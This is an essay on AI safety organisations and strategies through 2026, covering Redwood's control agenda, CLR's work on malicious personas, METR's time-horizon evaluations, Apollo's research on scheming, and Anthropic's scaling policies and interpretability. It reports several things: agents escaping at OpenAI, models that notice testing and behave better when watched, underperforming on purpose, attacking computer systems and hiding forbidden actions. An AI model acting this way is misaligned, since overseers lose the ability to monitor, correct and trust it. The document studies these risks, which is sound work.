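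By the end of 2023, Redwood's main aim was to limit the harm that a misaligned model could do, which it called "control". Researchers assume that a model may be working against the people using it and look for precautions that would still prevent a disaster. In an interview for McLean's *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood said that researchers should find out whether AIs could get around such precautions, and then improve the precautions.

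This is a much smaller ambition than solving alignment, and Redwood can make progress on it without knowing how to give a model good goals. If control works, companies could get useful labor, including safety research, out of models that nobody has managed to align. It would probably fail against an AI too capable for people to judge what it was doing, the case that worried Yudkowsky most. Redwood therefore relies on a period in which models are useful enough to help with alignment but not yet capable enough to escape. The escapes at OpenAI in 2026 made Redwood's work more relevant but also suggested that this period might be short.

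### Malicious personas and safer bargaining

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) is older than ARC and Redwood and aims to reduce s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. It grew out of the Foundational Research Institute, which studied how to reduce suffering in the far future. Jesse Clifton's 2019 research agenda focused on conflict between powerful AI systems. An AI might try to coerce a rival by threatening to cause whatever the rival most wants to prevent, which could be suffering if the rival cares about people.

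In 2025 the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) narrowed its research to two subjects. One is AI personas, the characters that a language model can adopt, each with its own manner and apparent values. CLR had contributed to research on "emergent misalignment", in which experimenters trained models to write code with hidden security flaws. Some models then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The training seemed to have strengthened a malicious persona, not just a habit of writing bad code. CLR later reported the same effect after training models on examples of reward hacking, and even on data that showed no bad behavior.

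CLR worries more about malicious AI than most safety groups do, because a spiteful AI might try to make people suffer. Bostrom's paperclip maker would kill everyone, but without aiming to cause suffering. CLR has been testing whether models become spiteful when they learn from zero-sum games. It also led work on "inoculation prompting", in which researchers ask for a bad behavior during training so that the model learns to do it on request rather than as part of its character. Anthropic found that this also stopped reward hacking from spreading into wider misbehavior.

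CLR's other subject is safe Pareto improvements. A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves at least one party better off and nobody worse off. Suppose two AIs are dividing 100 units of a resource, and each makes a final demand. If the demands add up to 100 or less, both get what they asked for. Otherwise they fight, and each loses 50. They could agree beforehand to make the same demands they would have made anyway, but to walk away with nothing instead of fighting. This improvement is "safe" because neither AI can end up worse off, whatever the demands are, so neither has to predict how the other will bargain.

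However, a milder penalty tempts both sides to demand more, so the AIs have to keep bargaining as though a clash would still lead to a fight. CLR is drafting policies that AI companies could adopt to make such agreements more likely, and is studying when its own proposals might backfire.

CLR's mission hasn't changed, but its new focus followed an interesting result and heavy staff turnover. Clifton stepped down as executive director in January 2025. Tristan Cook and Mia Taylor took over, and Taylor left that August. In a group this small, a few departures can change the agenda as much as a discovery can. CLR also cut back its community building because people had left. For 2026, it asked donors for $400,000 and planned to hire one to three more researchers for its experiments.

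### Seventeen experts and no agreed plan

In *Big Picture AI Safety*, published in May 2024 by the AI safety research nonprofit FAR.AI, Euan McLean asked whether the field had any shared idea of how its work would help. McLean interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024, using a standard list of questions that changed somewhat along the way. In one question, McLean asked them to imagine that the AI safety community had prevented AI from causing an existential catastrophe, and to explain what the community had done.

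Eight people, fewer than half of the group, mentioned technical solutions, and five of them meant thorough safety tests for the most advanced models. Seven mentioned regulation, though two others were unenthusiastic about it. Six wanted to spread a safety mindset among AI developers, four wanted a better basic science of AI, and three wanted to slow development down.

These counts are minimums, because McLean didn't raise every topic with everyone, and a person who never mentioned regulation may still support it. McLean chose participants partly for their seniority and diversity of opinion, and partly because they were easy to reach. All of them took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously. Nobody from MIRI was available, although several participants criticized it. The study shows that well-informed people had quite different theories of change, but this sample can't show how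 common each view was in the field.

A handful objected to the question itself and thought the field spent too much time on theories of impact. Richard Ngo, who worked at OpenAI, told McLean it was "almost axiomatic that understanding things helps", usually in ways nobody can predict. This fairly describes much of science, but donors can't use it to choose between two research projects, and a group that holds this view has little reason to change course.

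People agreed more about what had gone wrong. Nine thought the field had relied too heavily on abstract arguments such as Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's. Evan Hubinger, a former MIRI researcher at Anthropic, defended the old theoretical work, saying researchers had no highly capable general models to experiment on at the time. Now that they did, he thought the best work was "all empirical". His explanation fits ARC, Redwood and CLR, which all moved toward studying real models as the models improved.

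The experts also disagreed about how to test models. Six favored studying models' internal workings, while four favored testing their behavior. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who later joined METR, thought behavioral tests could provide up to 85 percent of what the field needed, and doubted there was time to wait for breakthroughs in understanding models' internals. Hubinger thought only examining a model's internals could reliably rule out deception.

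### What evaluations are supposed to achieve

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. It can make the model safer only if someone acts on the result.

Cotra described one way this could happen in the interview with McLean. A company tests each new model and sees from the trend that a model three generations away is likely to be dangerous. It has already written down what it will do at that point, such as improving its security and informing certain officials, so it has time to prepare. Companies have made commitments of this kind. Evaluators can also give their results to governments, which otherwise depend on what companies tell them. METR works with the British AI Security Institute and gives technical help to the European AI Office. Evaluators can also publish their results so that voters, journalists and other researchers can draw their own conclusions.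 METR now says that it exists to "inform the public about the risks and capabilities of advanced AI systems".

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, defined as the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR measures length by how long the task takes a skilled person. It pays professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times the successful attempts. It then gives AI agents the same tasks and fits a curve to each model's results. The curve has this form:

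chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs to do the task, h is the model's time horizon, and b sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model has a 50 percent chance of success. If h is two hours and b is 1, the model has an 80 percent chance on a half-hour task and a 20 percent chance on an eight-hour task.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures task difficulty, though people often misread it as how long an AI can work alone. Agents usually finish much faster than people do. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model can do any two hours of somebody's job, because the tasks are self-contained, a computer can score them, and METR's human testers start without background knowledge, as a new hire would.

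The first time-horizon paper found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which is slightly more than a threefold increase each year. Using a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) estimated that they had doubled about every 131 days since 2023, or roughly sevenfold growth each year. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that AI was still improving exponentially on work that a computer can check.

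In *Against the METR graph*, a critical article on the AI news site Transformer, a Google DeepMind engineer calls the graph "many people's first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal". Readers have to accept a long argument to be persuaded by a warning about extinction, but with the graph they only have to imagine that the line keeps rising.

### Is the line as solid as it looks?

The trend is more robust than the individual estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between people, could put a model's estimated horizon off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

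Some doublings are also harder than others. The statistician William Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. A model can therefore go from 3 minutes to 30 with little improvement but must improve much more to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases, so some of the early growth was easier than the graph suggests.

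In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations from METR's data with what OpenAI and Google had reported about AI in their own research. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These gaps are a strong reason not to read METR's graph as a forecast of when AI will replace researchers. They don't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly, since METR had already reported that agents do worse on messier work.

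METR says that capabilities are "getting harder to measure", and its difficulties have grown all year. The newest models could already do most of the tasks in the larger set that METR released in January. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released soon afterwards, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, but the margin of error ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, as Cotra noted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. By May, METR was warning that it couldn't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. The obvious remedy is longer tasks, but a 24-hour task takes a professional three working days, and METR needs people who can finish it.

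Some older methods have stopped working. In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which software developers did some tasks with AI and others without it, and found that AI slowed experienced developers down. When METR repeated the trial, some developers refused to take part, or withheld the tasks where they expected AI to help most, because they didn't want to work without it. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR called the method unreliable for this reason. It also reported that models typically detect when someone is testing them and behave better as a result.

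Tasks that depend on judgment are also hard to score, because no program can check the answer. METR added some of these tasks in November. It asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Newsroom America reported that models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Rapid progress on checkable tasks may be weak evidence of these abilities, which matter a great deal for deciding what research to do next.

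METR has responded by investigating companies as well as testing models. In its *Progress Report* (2025), published late that year, it said it aimed to assess the near-term risk of losing control of advanced AI across the whole industry. The following autumn, it used internal data and staff interviews to examine how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that METR estimated capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz was surprised mainly that METR's team hadn't expected this result.

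The same investigation tested whether measurements trigger company commitments. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold Anthropic had set for itself. An outside evaluator can publish this judgment, but it can't make the company agree. A commitment triggers action only if its wording leaves little room for dispute about whether a model has reached the threshold.

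### Apollo turns from testing to prediction

Apollo Research began in May 2023, when interest in testing models was growing quickly. A year later, Apollo Research (2024) called itself an evaluation organization for "risks from deceptively aligned AI systems", meaning AIs that only appear to share people's goals. It combined behavioral tests with interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and hoped eventually to look for deception directly. It also had a small governance team. For the Bletchley Park summit, it had shown that a language model under pressure could deceive the person it was working for.

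In January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it would leave the charity that had hosted it and become a public benefit corporation. It described its mission as understanding and addressing "extreme risks from frontier AI systems". It said demand for its work was growing quickly and would be hard to meet as a nonprofit. It also set up a separate team to sell safety products, starting with software that monitors AI agents. Money is a good explanation for the change, and Apollo was fairly open about this, saying it expected AI safety to become a large market and wanted to help build it.

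In *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), Apollo said its agenda had shifted from evaluating scheming to a "Science of Scheming". An AI schemes when it pursues its own goals while hiding its intentions. Testing today's models can't show what the next generation will do, so Apollo now studies how a model's behavior changes as developers train it on longer tasks and as it becomes more aware of its situation. It wants to know whether future models will have misaligned preferences by default, and whether training against those preferences will fail. Evaluations have become the company's second priority. Its website now lists its work under science, monitoring and governance, with no separate heading for interpretability.

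In September 2026 Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, told a US Senate subcommittee that the tools for detecting misaligned AI were getting worse while AI was rapidly improving. In *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*, Hobbhahn (2026) illustrated this improvement with a task to speed up the code for training a small model. Claude made the code three times as fast in May 2025 and 52 times as fast in April 2026.

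### Can evaluations make people feel too safe?

Critics of evaluations worry that a good result may reassure people more than it should. A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but failing to find one may only mean that the testers didn't look in the right way. A model that detects it is being tested can conceal how it would behave elsewhere. Once a company can announce that outsiders have examined its model, the public and officials may stop asking questions, and the company may release a model it would otherwise have held back.

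Payment makes this worse, because Apollo asks the companies it evaluates to pay the market rate. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it says that it refuses fees that depend on the outcome and bars anyone with a financial interest in a company from working on its evaluation. These rules are sensible, but they don't stop a dissatisfied client from hiring a gentler evaluator next time. Apollo's monitoring product also gives it a reason to keep AI companies as customers.

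Evaluators accept much of the criticism and have tried to answer it by checking their own tests. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, METR used AI to review the model's reasoning for signs that it was deliberately underperforming. OpenAI also answered a list of questions about whether anything could make the results misleading. METR wrote in its summer *Progress Report* (2025) that the answers made it more confident. But METR had to trust those answers, and its review of the model's reasoning depends on that reasoning showing what the model is actually doing.

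In September 2026, Cotra offered a more fundamental reply in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), written in a personal capacity. Cotra argued that evaluators shouldn't yet try to verify that AI is safe, because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to confirm or refute. Instead, evaluators should investigate and publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that outside scientists can reach their own conclusions. Other companies could then copy precautions that work, and everyone could see which evaluators were competent and which were too friendly to the companies.

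This is the best answer to the worry about false assurance, because it gives readers something to check, so they don't have to trust a verdict. Anthropic has moved partway toward it. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's and that METR would publish its risk assessments.

But six weeks after Cotra's essay, METR had to publish its findings about Anthropic without most of the evidence it had found most informative, because Anthropic had removed it, saying that it could help other AI developers move faster. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lists what METR could and couldn't discuss, so readers can at least tell how much they are taking on trust. Its conclusion was alarming, so it hardly gave readers false comfort.

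Apollo is now trying a similar arrangement at OpenAI. In November it announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its staff would spend four months inside the company, looking for signs that models try to undermine their own alignment or that of their successors. OpenAI agreed that Apollo could publicly explain the limits on its work. Apollo soon did so, EconoTimes reported in *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), saying that OpenAI had narrowed the project and that Apollo might be unable to reach a definite finding.

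## 2021–2026: Anthropic's case for safety research at the frontier

Evaluators such as METR and Apollo depend on AI companies for access to the most capable models, but Anthropic's founders decided to build their own models. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and started Anthropic in 2021.

Early news reports attributed the split to how commercial OpenAI had become after Microsoft invested in it. Dario Amodei has since denied in interviews that the Microsoft deal was the reason. He said the group believed that models would keep improving as developers used more computing power, and that somebody also had to work out how to make them safe. He said it was unproductive to keep arguing with someone else's vision, and better to leave with people he trusted. OpenAI's leaders said they held both beliefs too, so the disagreement was probably about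 whom to trust to act on them.

Anthropic called itself an AI safety and research company that would build reliable, interpretable and steerable systems. It was a public benefit corporation with no nonprofit parent. Jaan Tallinn led its first investment round, of $124 million.

### Why a safety company would build frontier models

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) is the main early statement of the company's reasoning. Several of the founders had shown in 2019 that models improve predictably with size and data. Anthropic expected developers to use about 1,000 times as much computing power for their largest models within five years. It put the chance of broadly human-level AI within a decade above 10 percent, and nobody knew how to train such a system to behave well.

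Anthropic argued that safety researchers needed the largest models because the worst problems might appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods also don't work on small models. In Constitutional AI, for example, a model criticizes and revises its own answers according to written principles and then learns from the revisions, so it must be a competent critic. Researchers also need to see how a method's effects change as models grow. If large models are dangerous, only experiments on large models are likely to prove it. Renting access to another company's model isn't enough for researchers who want to retrain it or study its internals.

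Anthropic acknowledged that this kind of safety research could speed up the release of dangerous technology. As an example of its restraint, it said it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and kept it for research. By its account, it began to release Claude only when Claude was no longer so far ahead of publicly available systems.

Anthropic didn't explain how it would pay for so much computing power. OpenAI had faced the same problem in 2019 and turned to investors. Anthropic also raised money from investors, and it sold access to Claude. The company also wrote little about its rivals. In *Anthropic*, a set of notes on the document, Matuschak objected that everyone involved would have "enormous net incentives to accelerate", and asked why other laboratories would take notice of Anthropic's safety research.

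Dario Amodei answers the question about rivals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) by describing a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic publishes safety techniques that others can use and attracts talented people with its responsible practices, putting pressure on rivals to match those practices. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice drew them to Anthropic. After a few do, he says, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice.

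### Planning for three possible worlds

Anthropic didn't claim to know how hard alignment would be, so it planned for three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing methods are largely enough for alignment, and the main dangers are misuse, lost jobs and shifts in international power. Anthropic would then help bring about AI's benefits sooner and might turn to advising policymakers.

In the intermediate scenario, AI could cause a catastrophe, but a large scientific effort can prevent it. Anthropic expected its research to matter most here, because the company could find and share safe ways to train powerful systems.

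In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, so nobody should build one. Anthropic would then gather evidence that safety methods fail and "sound the alarm". If the problem were very hard but not hopeless, Anthropic might support a halt while research continued.

A company that sells AI would thus have to argue for stopping its own industry, and Anthropic set no criterion for when it would do so. Such a criterion would be hard to write. As Anthropic pointed out, the pessimistic world might look like the optimistic one until someone built a very powerful system, because a deceptive model could pass the same tests as a safe one. Anthropic therefore promised to act as though it might be in the pessimistic world until it had sufficient evidence that it wasn't.

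By November 2026 Amodei had reversed the burden of proof, writing that he believed it was possible to build AI safely and that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

### From a promise to pause to a promise to report

Anthropic came closest to such a test in September 2023, with its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy defined levels of dangerous ability, modeled on the safety levels for biology laboratories, and the protections each required. It required Anthropic to pause training if its models improved faster than its protections. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) restates the original promise as "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" its safeguards would keep the risks acceptable. In May 2025 the company applied the third level's protections to a model for the first time.

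Version 3.0 of the policy, which Anthropic announced on February 24, 2026, dropped this fixed condition (Anthropic, 2026). The company divided its old requirements into measures it would take by itself and measures it thought the whole industry should take, under the heading "Our Recommendations for Industry-Wide Safety". An appendix is titled "Commitments Related to Competitors". Anthropic now promised to delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also promised to publish regular risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals.

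Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that stopped would no longer be able to do useful safety research. It also thought that no company could meet some of the strictest security requirements by itself. Dafoe had already described the first of these problems in 2017, and Anthropic's old policy had warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. Anthropic more likely changed the policy when it did because it was getting close to requirements it didn't expect to meet.

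The new promise has little force when no company is clearly ahead. In its Charter, OpenAI made a promise with the opposite condition, to stop competing if a careful rival was about to win. Two evenly matched companies could keep both promises and still race each other.

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* cautiously approves of the change. Anthropic was the first company to publish such a policy, and GovAI thought it was better for the company to be honest about its limits than to make commitments it wouldn't keep. But GovAI worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies, and noted that the new reports still relied largely on Anthropic's account of itself.

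The roadmap does give outsiders something to check. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of matching, with its own methods, everything the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty program could do to get around its safeguards on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal in October, almost three months early. However, Anthropic chose both the goal and the comparison, and missing a roadmap goal doesn't oblige it to stop training. By July Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4, which has the same main sections as 3.0.

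### Better research and better rivals?

Having its own frontier models has clearly helped Anthropic with some research. When Claude misbehaves, Anthropic's researchers can look inside the model for the cause, which outsiders can do only with the company's help. But small groups have made important discoveries without building large models. For instance, the Center on Long-Term Risk contributed to the work on emergent misalignment with only a handful of researchers.

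Amodei now thinks researchers could have learned little about alignment from the models of 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that slowing down to study them would have been like studying human psychology by "performing experiments on bacteria". This is an awkward position for the head of Anthropic, which argued in 2023 that it already needed frontier models for safety research. If only nearly dangerous models are informative, researchers will have little time to learn from them unless developers slow down.

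Other companies copied Anthropic's scaling policy. OpenAI published a similar framework three months later, and by February 2025 at least seven other companies had policies of this kind. Governments deserve some of the credit, because 16 companies had promised at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish such policies. Anthropic's example therefore explains the early policies better than the later ones.

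Anthropic also committed in September 2026 to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. The White House's accord with AI companies that month recommended similar steps, and by November Apollo had staff inside OpenAI. This sequence fits the Race to the Top well, although OpenAI needed to reassure people anyway after a recent serious accident.

Anthropic's influence on legislation is less clearly good. In October 2026, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that a leaked bill the company had drafted might be no better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. The next month, Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further, a position Mowshowitz welcomed.

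### Did Anthropic speed up the race?

Critics say that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and employees the impression that it would not push the frontier forward. Amodei left Dustin Moskovitz, one of those investors, believing that Anthropic had committed not to meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch. The company never made this promise publicly. In March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus, which it presented as better than its rivals' best models. Karpf (2026) wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that by September 2026 Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he argued that its chief executive should therefore not set the pace.

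Amodei accepts part of the criticism. He thinks a company can pull others toward better practices more strongly if it leads, but that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He also admits that a company in second place can still influence the others, if less strongly, which weakens the case for leading. He says that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission, and that its record justifies the strategy overall. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that Anthropic draws its rivals into two races, one toward superintelligence and one toward better safety practices. He thinks this is a bad bargain because even the best current practices are far from good enough.

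The reply depends on a comparison with a world without Anthropic, which nobody can observe. For the early years the comparison probably favors the company, because OpenAI started the commercial race with ChatGPT while Anthropic was using Claude only for research. Since 2024 the critics have had the better case, because another strong competitor shortens everyone's lead and leaves less time for precautions. Anthropic's founders might otherwise have stayed at OpenAI and advanced its models, so the net effect is smaller than Anthropic's present position suggests.

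In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the anonymous forum writer CA23 (2026) infers a different plan from the company's behavior. In this reading, Anthropic is racing to build the most capable AI it can control, and will then pause to do alignment research until its lead runs out. This plan resembles the fallback that Scott Alexander wants to preserve. CA23 objects that Anthropic's lead will probably be less than a month, but grants that the company has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

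In September 2026 Amodei called for AI companies to slow down. His reasons were that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, because it was helping to build its successors, and that the agents that escaped at OpenAI had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of more capable agents could take over the internet. He still opposed a full pause, which he considered infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

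In *Frontier Overhangs*, Thompson (2026) accepted that the call might be sincere but pointed out that the leading laboratories would benefit from time to deal with the consequences of their models' rapid progress. A shared slowdown would also protect Anthropic's lead. A sacrifice that rivals don't share would be better evidence of sincerity. Faisal (2026) reported in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that in late November Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by six weeks. The delay is a real sacrifice, but six weeks is only about a third of METR's estimated doubling time for AI time horizons.

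### Researchers give up on complete reverse engineering

Anthropic relied heavily on mechanistic interpretability to find out which of its three scenarios it was in, and in 2023 it called this research a "big, risky bet." Researchers aimed to translate a neural network into steps that people could read, as an engineer might reverse-engineer a suspicious program. They could then review a model as they would review code, and might be able to tell a well-behaved model from one that was only pretending to be. In a later essay, Amodei hoped that looking inside models might let companies systematically block every trick for getting forbidden answers out of them.

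The main obstacle is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so each neuron takes part in many of them. Researchers tried to separate the concepts by training a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the model's internal activity as a sum:

activity ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here the activity is a list of numbers from one point inside the model. Each d is a direction that ideally stands for one concept, and each f measures how strongly that concept is present. Training penalizes the second network for using many concepts at once, so nearly all the f's are zero and a person has only a few to interpret. In 2024 Anthropic found millions of such concepts in one version of Claude, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge.

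But the sum is only approximate, and what it leaves out may matter. A list of concepts also doesn't explain how the model uses them. When Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to detect harmful requests with sparse autoencoders, a much simpler tool called a probe worked better. A probe multiplies the numbers in the model's activity by a set of weights and adds up the results. Researchers choose the weights so that the total is high for harmful examples and low for harmless ones. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, told 80,000 Hours in July 2025 that he had become "a big convert to probes".

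That December the team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to work that could "directly solve problems on the critical path to AGI going well", and that it would measure its progress by experiments. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) gave an example from Anthropic, whose researchers had studied a version of Claude that could tell when someone was testing it. They changed its behavior by adding a chosen direction to its internal activity, and simple ways of finding that direction worked better than complicated ones. Nanda no longer expected to read all of a model's thoughts. He hoped, according to Wiblin's summary of the July interview, that recognizing 90 percent of a model's concepts 90 percent of the time would be enough to get by if researchers combined this with other methods.

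One drawback of the change is that a probe finds only what researchers have trained it to look for, while complete reverse engineering might have revealed dangers that nobody had imagined. Some researchers also object to judging basic science by its short-term uses, since Newton could not have predicted how people would use mechanics. Researchers at OpenAI were still pursuing the ambitious version, so the field had not committed entirely to the pragmatic one.

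Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) recalled that the team had aimed at "fully understanding the mechanisms of neural network models". It now favors work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting a model's unstated bad intentions and tracing the causes of bad behavior, along with some basic science.

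Lindsey's reasons come mostly from newer models. Developers often monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes out, but Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without written reasoning. Claude and other AI systems had also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and these incidents needed investigation. Alignment training "often generalizes poorly", so the team wants to predict how a given kind of training will affect a model.

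DeepMind's researchers changed course because their methods had disappointed them, while Anthropic's did so because they had urgent work to do. The similar conclusions at two competing companies suggest that evidence mattered more than either employer's priorities, although the conclusions weren't independent, because staff move between the companies and read one another's work. The change also leaves a gap in Anthropic's 2023 plan. Anthropic can catch more cases of misbehavior, but it has put off the complete audit that might have shown whether a well-behaved model was safe or only acting as if it were.

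### Kaplan's answer to OpenAI

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered OpenAI's proposal to limit AI progress by perplexity on December 4, 2026. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published scores for models going back to GPT-3.5, and they showed a sharp acceleration. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that perplexity had fallen by about 2 percent a year until early 2026 and by about 14 percent a year since then (about 0.022 and 0.156 a year in loss, the logarithm of perplexity).

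In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in return and offered to work on shared measures. He agreed that AI must not improve itself without human oversight, but he thought basing a limit on loss had three drawbacks.

Loss measures a model after it has learned to predict text but before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems and write code. Much of the recent progress came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared the losses of OpenAI's models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of general ability. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. A limit set between those losses would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

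Companies could also cheat. Kaplan thought they could change a model's training so that its loss looked worse without making the model weaker. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagined a very capable model that never uses the letter Z, which would make it bad at predicting ordinary text without making anyone safer.

Kaplan also worried that a limit on the first stage would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behavior. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

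Pachocki had already conceded that perplexity misses progress outside the first stage and is hard to compare between laboratories, and he had proposed combining it with other measurements. The two companies therefore disagree less than the exchange makes it seem. Larsen and colleagues thought limiting perplexity would be good, but not as good as other ways of slowing AI down.

Limits on computing power have a similar weakness. Kaplan repeated a disclosure by another Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, that the company had trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. President Biden's reporting rule would not have covered those models even if it had survived.

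Kaplan wants laboratories to track three more things: a model's general ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measures could support Amodei's proposal that companies wait a set number of days before using a new frontier model for AI research. They reflect the danger more directly than perplexity does, but they are easier to dispute. METR and Anthropic had already disagreed about whether the company's models had crossed its own early warning threshold for automated research. Kaplan therefore wants outside auditors to work inside each laboratory and check the figures.
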